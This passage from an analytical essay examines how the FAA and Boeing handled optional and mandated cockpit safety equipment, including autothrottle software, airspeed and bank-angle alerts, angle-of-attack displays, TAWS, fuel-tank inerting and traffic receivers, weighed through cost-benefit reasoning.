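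From 2006, Boeing's new 737s had improved software that kept the autothrottle out of landing mode if the two altimeters differed by more than 20 feet. Boeing told airlines how to get it for aircraft with the same make of autothrottle, but neither the FAA nor any other authority required it. About 1,200 older 737s, including the one that crashed, had another manufacturer's autothrottle and could not use the software.

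Boeing's 2004 decision looked reasonable based on the reported numbers. By mid-2009, Boeing had a dozen reports of the autothrottle entering landing mode too early, or about one per four million flight hours. The Dutch investigators calculated that this was well below the rate that required corrective action.

However, the reports greatly understated how often the altimeter fault occurred. The recorders on the accident aircraft showed 148 false heights in 1,143 flights over ten months, but pilots had reported only a few of them. On two recent flights the autothrottle had entered landing mode early, and neither crew reported it because the fault did not recur. The rate was also an average over all flight hours, although the fault is dangerous only on approach. If an approach takes 10 minutes of a two-hour flight, the rate during approaches is twelve times the average.

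The FAA proposed its first directive on the fault in September 2010 and made it final in October 2012. It estimated that the directive covered 207 US aircraft, at $85 each to check the software and another $85 to install the new version where necessary. The 2014 directive then covered the older autothrottles. AVweb's *FAA Proposes 737 Autothrottle AD* traced that directive to the Turkish crash. Operators had until September 2017 to comply, eight and a half years after the accident.

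The labor for both directives came to less than $80,000 in the United States. The reworked computers cost more, but they would have had to be very expensive to fail a cost-benefit test. At the 2012 value of a statistical life, preventing the nine deaths was worth about $82 million, or $68,000 for each of the 1,200 older aircraft. That calculation uses hindsight by treating the crash as certain. If analysts in 2006 had put the chance of such a crash at one in four, a fix that prevented it would still have been worth up to $17,000 per aircraft.

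The crew also made mistakes. Their airline's rules required them to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land. In a study for the Dutch investigators, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) treated the accident as an "automation surprise". No manual told pilots that the left altimeter controlled the autothrottle even when they were using the right autopilot.

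The New York Times reported in 2020 that the Dutch investigators had left out or played down criticism of Boeing after objections from an American team that included Boeing and federal safety officials. The published Dutch report still contains the main criticism, that the autothrottle's design and the false readings should have led Boeing to recognise a safety problem in 2004.

### Helios, Aeroflot-Nord and the fixes left optional

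Boeing later cited the Turkish crash and two others when it asked to keep the 737's old alerts on the MAX. On Helios Airways Flight 522 in August 2005, a horn warned the crew that the cabin was losing pressure. The 737 used the same horn to warn that the aircraft was set up incorrectly for takeoff, and the pilots took it for a false alarm of that kind. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel near Athens. All 121 people on board died.

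On Aeroflot-Nord Flight 821 in September 2008, the captain lost his sense of which way was up while flying through cloud at night. As the aircraft rolled left, an automated voice called out "bank angle" but did not indicate which way to correct. He turned the wrong way, and all 88 people on board died. Tests afterwards suggested that he may have been drunk.

After the Helios crash, Boeing added a light that identifies a pressure problem. After the other two crashes, it added voice alerts, one for low airspeed and one that tells the pilot to roll right or left. The Seattle Times reported that the FAA never required the two voice alerts. US airlines installed them voluntarily, but some foreign airlines may not have.

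The value of those two alerts depends heavily on fitting them to aircraft already in service. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of US government and industry experts, estimated how much such equipment could reduce the risk in 2025 of accidents in which pilots lose track of their speed or attitude.

| Aircraft | Low-airspeed alert | Bank-angle alert with recovery guidance |
|---|---|---|
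| Models no longer in production, retrofitted | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Models in production without fly-by-wire, new aircraft only | 0.7% | 1% |
| Models in production without fly-by-wire, new aircraft and retrofits | 2.6% | 6.6% |

The team's plan *SE 205.4* (2018) provides the figures for models no longer in production, about 2,000 aircraft, and *SE 204.5* (2018) provides the others. Among models still in production, retrofits multiplied the benefit by about four for the airspeed alert and more than six for the roll guidance. Putting a better alert only on new aircraft therefore loses most of its potential benefit for years.

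Even so, a mandate is hard to justify on these numbers. As an illustration, if accidents of this kind killed an average of 10 people a year, a 4.4 percent reduction would save 0.44 lives a year. That is worth about $6.2 million, or about $3,100 for each of the 2,000 older aircraft. Over ten years, discounted at 7 percent, the alert would be worth about $22,000 per aircraft. A software update might cost less than that, but new displays and wiring in an old cockpit would almost certainly cost more.

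### Low-airspeed alerts after Colgan and Asiana

Thirteen days before the Turkish crash, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a turboprop, stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. A letter to aircraft operators from the manufacturer MHI reproduces the NTSB's findings. The NTSB blamed the captain's response to the stick shaker and found that neither pilot had noticed the airspeed falling toward the low-speed mark on the display.

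In its Colgan recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to require an audible and visual alert before the stick shaker activates on all commercial aircraft. The request replaced two similar ones from 2003. The NTSB classifies the FAA's response as unacceptable in its list of those recommendations (NTSB, 2022).

The FAA gave the question to a working group of its advisory committee. The group reported in April 2011 on alerts for new designs, and the FAA then asked it whether existing aircraft should have them too. Its second report came out in March 2013. When the FAA gave the committee a related task in 2018, the agency had still issued no new requirement for airlines.

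On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, came in too slow and struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, killing three people. The 777 already had a low-airspeed alert, but the NTSB concluded that it came too late for the crew to recover. The NTSB then asked for a panel to design "context-dependent" alerts, which could sound earlier when an aircraft was near the ground with its engines at idle.

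The Asiana accident supports part of the FAA's caution. If the agency had quickly required every airliner to carry an alert like the 777's, airlines would have paid for one that failed when crews have the least time. That justifies a delay while engineers design a better alert, but it doesn't explain why the FAA had no rule five years after the second report. Even an imperfect alert might have helped the Colgan crew, who were higher and had longer to react.

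### Angle-of-attack displays after Cali

Angle-of-attack displays are the equipment the FAA has refused to require for the longest time. On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 struck a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after the crew made navigation errors, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. When the ground warning sounded, the pilot pulled up until the stick shaker started, then lowered the nose a little.

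Investigators concluded that an angle-of-attack display would have let the pilot fly closer to the stall and climb more steeply, with a better chance of clearing the mountain. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to the FAA, the NTSB asked for these displays on all airliners and for training in how to use them. The FAA has not required the displays.

Twenty-three years after the request, Campbell reviewed the evidence for the FAA in *A Review of Angle-of-Attack Display Research From 1958–2014* (2019) and found very little research on airliners. In the most relevant study, Dutch researchers put pilots in a simulator with four different displays. A separate angle-of-attack dial made no measurable difference to how well the pilots recovered from an upset or recognised a failed airspeed indicator. A marker on the main display, similar to one Boeing aircraft already have, did slightly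 better.

Other results were mixed. When researchers made the airspeed indicator stick during a simulated landing in a small aircraft, pilots who had an angle-of-attack display and had trained with it held their speed better than those without one. In a larger trial, 84 pilots of small aircraft flew 507 approaches, and the display made no significant difference overall. Pilots who had the display but no training in it did worse than the others on approaches with a simulated engine failure. Campbell also searched NASA's database of voluntary incident reports and found eight reports in which a display had helped a crew. These show that displays are sometimes useful, but not how often, and pilots seldom report a display that gave them no useful information.

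This evidence does not support a mandate, so the FAA's refusal was probably reasonable. But Campbell concluded that the case for displays in airliners still needed a comprehensive cost-benefit analysis. The FAA had gone more than two decades without the study that would settle the question, and in that time the crash of Air France Flight 447 renewed the argument. Flying's *FAA Advocates Angle Of Attack Sensors, Training* reports that a 2024 FAA bulletin advises owners of small private aircraft to install angle-of-attack or low-airspeed alerting voluntarily.

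### Terrain warnings

The Cali crash also led to equipment with a much clearer benefit. The ground-warning system on Flight 965 measured only the height directly below the aircraft, so it warned the crew of the steep mountain ahead little more than ten seconds before impact. The newer terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn the crew about a minute before impact. In the same 1996 letter, the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate this technology and require it if it worked.

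In March 2000, the FAA required TAWS for turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats, and it gave existing aircraft until March 2005 to comply. In the two decades after that deadline, no large US passenger airliner flew into terrain while its crew was in control of it. Such accidents had been one of the main types of airliner crash.

Satellite navigation, better approach procedures and training helped along with TAWS, and some aircraft that had TAWS still crashed. In 2010 an Airblue A321 hit hills near Islamabad after the captain ignored repeated warnings, and 152 people died. In 2013 a UPS cargo jet flew into a hillside short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. UPS had not installed a newer version of the warning software that would have sounded a few seconds earlier.

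Even allowing for these doubts, the sum is large. At today's value of a statistical life, the 159 deaths at Cali come to about $2.3 billion. Preventing one such accident would justify spending more than $320,000 on each aircraft in a hypothetical fleet of 7,000 airliners.

TAWS had advantages over the angle-of-attack display as a candidate for a mandate. It addressed a frequent kind of accident, so analysts had many crashes to count. It also gave pilots a simple instruction and time to follow it, while the display would have helped the Cali crew only in the last few seconds, and only if they had trained to use it.

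### Fuel tanks and early cost estimates

When a fuel tank is nearly empty, the vapour in it can explode. In July 1996 the centre tank of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, blew up off New York and killed all 230 people on board. The NTSB wanted airliners to have inerting systems, which fill the empty space in the tank with air that contains too little oxygen for the vapour to burn.

Industry-led groups advised the FAA against inerting in 1998 and 2001, estimating that it would cost $10 billion or more. FAA engineers kept working on the idea. They found that a tank needed less protection than earlier designs had assumed, and built a simpler system that used air pressure from the engines instead of heavy compressors. When the FAA proposed a rule in 2005, it estimated the cost at $808 million over 49 years, including $313 million to refit existing aircraft, and compared this with a cost of $1.2 billion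 for a single explosion in flight. It issued the final rule in 2008.

The estimate fell by more than nine-tenths in a few years. The drop does not mean that the industry groups inflated their figures, because they had priced different systems, some of which needed new equipment at every airport, while the FAA's rule dealt mainly with the tanks most likely to explode. The 2005 figure was also a forecast, and the agency had an interest in keeping it low. Still, the episode shows how an early estimate can be wrong without dishonesty, because it is based on the equipment that exists at the time, before anyone has a strong reason to find a cheaper design.

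The benefits of fuel-tank inerting are much harder to check than those of TAWS, because fuel-tank explosions were so rare before the rule that years without one are weak evidence that it works. The FAA may have been right to require inerting, but the accident record will probably never be enough to confirm it.

### Cockpit traffic displays

A 2010 FAA rule has required aircraft in most busy US airspace to broadcast their position by radio since January 2020. The rule did not require aircraft to carry equipment that receives these broadcasts and shows pilots nearby traffic, although the NTSB had argued for it. The FAA considered this equipment too immature and its benefits too uncertain to justify the cost.

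On 29 January 2025, an American Eagle regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In December 2025 the Senate passed a bill that would require aircraft that must broadcast their position to carry receivers too by the end of 2031. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through this system when it crashed, so a receiver would not have given the jet's crew its full benefit. It might still have shown them the helicopter, because such receivers also get traffic information from air traffic radar. At the current value per life, the 67 deaths come to about $950 million, which is a strong argument for the receivers only if similar accidents are likely to recur.

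### Do agencies usually get the cost right?

In 2000, economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson published a study comparing forecasts with outcomes for other kinds of regulation. It covered more than two dozen rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. They found that agencies overestimated a rule's total cost more often than they underestimated it. One reason was that new technology let companies comply more cheaply than expected. Another was that some rules had less effect than planned, so companies spent less.

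That second reason matters for equipment. If a rule costs half as much as expected because only half the aircraft have to change, its benefits shrink too, so a low cost is a good result only if the equipment is installed and working.

In 2005 the White House budget office reviewed 47 federal rules whose estimated benefits and costs had later been checked. Agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 and underestimated it for 14. They often exaggerate benefits as well as costs, so the common belief that they exaggerate costs and should therefore regulate more is only half supported.

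Neither study focused on aviation, and both could include only rules that someone had later evaluated. They give some reason to doubt a very large early estimate, such as Boeing's $10 billion for a modern alerting system, but they can't be used to calculate how much to adjust it. The fuel-tank case is more comparable because it also involved redesigning existing airliners, but it is a single case that drew attention partly because the estimate fell so far.

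### Refusals that nobody remembers

The same problem affects the whole record of equipment decisions because people usually look back at a rejected fix only after an accident, as they did with the MAX.

Judging the FAA's refusals by the accidents that followed can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose the FAA turns down 50 proposals, each of which would cost $200 million and have a 2 percent chance of preventing an accident with $1.5 billion in losses. Each proposal's expected benefit is only $30 million, so every refusal is sound, and together the refusals save $10 billion. Yet there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 50 accidents will happen. Anyone who looks back at that accident will see that the FAA knew of the danger and rejected a fix, and that a hundred people died.

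The radio-altimeter fault does not fit this pattern. The false readings were frequent and underreported, and Boeing had already written software that dealt with the problem on newer aircraft. A good test of a past refusal is whether the people who made it used the information they had or could easily have collected, and whether they reconsidered when they got more.

A fair audit of the FAA would follow, for two decades, every safety proposal it rejected in a given year, including those that no accident report has mentioned. It would also need to cover the equipment the FAA did require, since airlines may have spent a great deal on alerts that never prevented anything.
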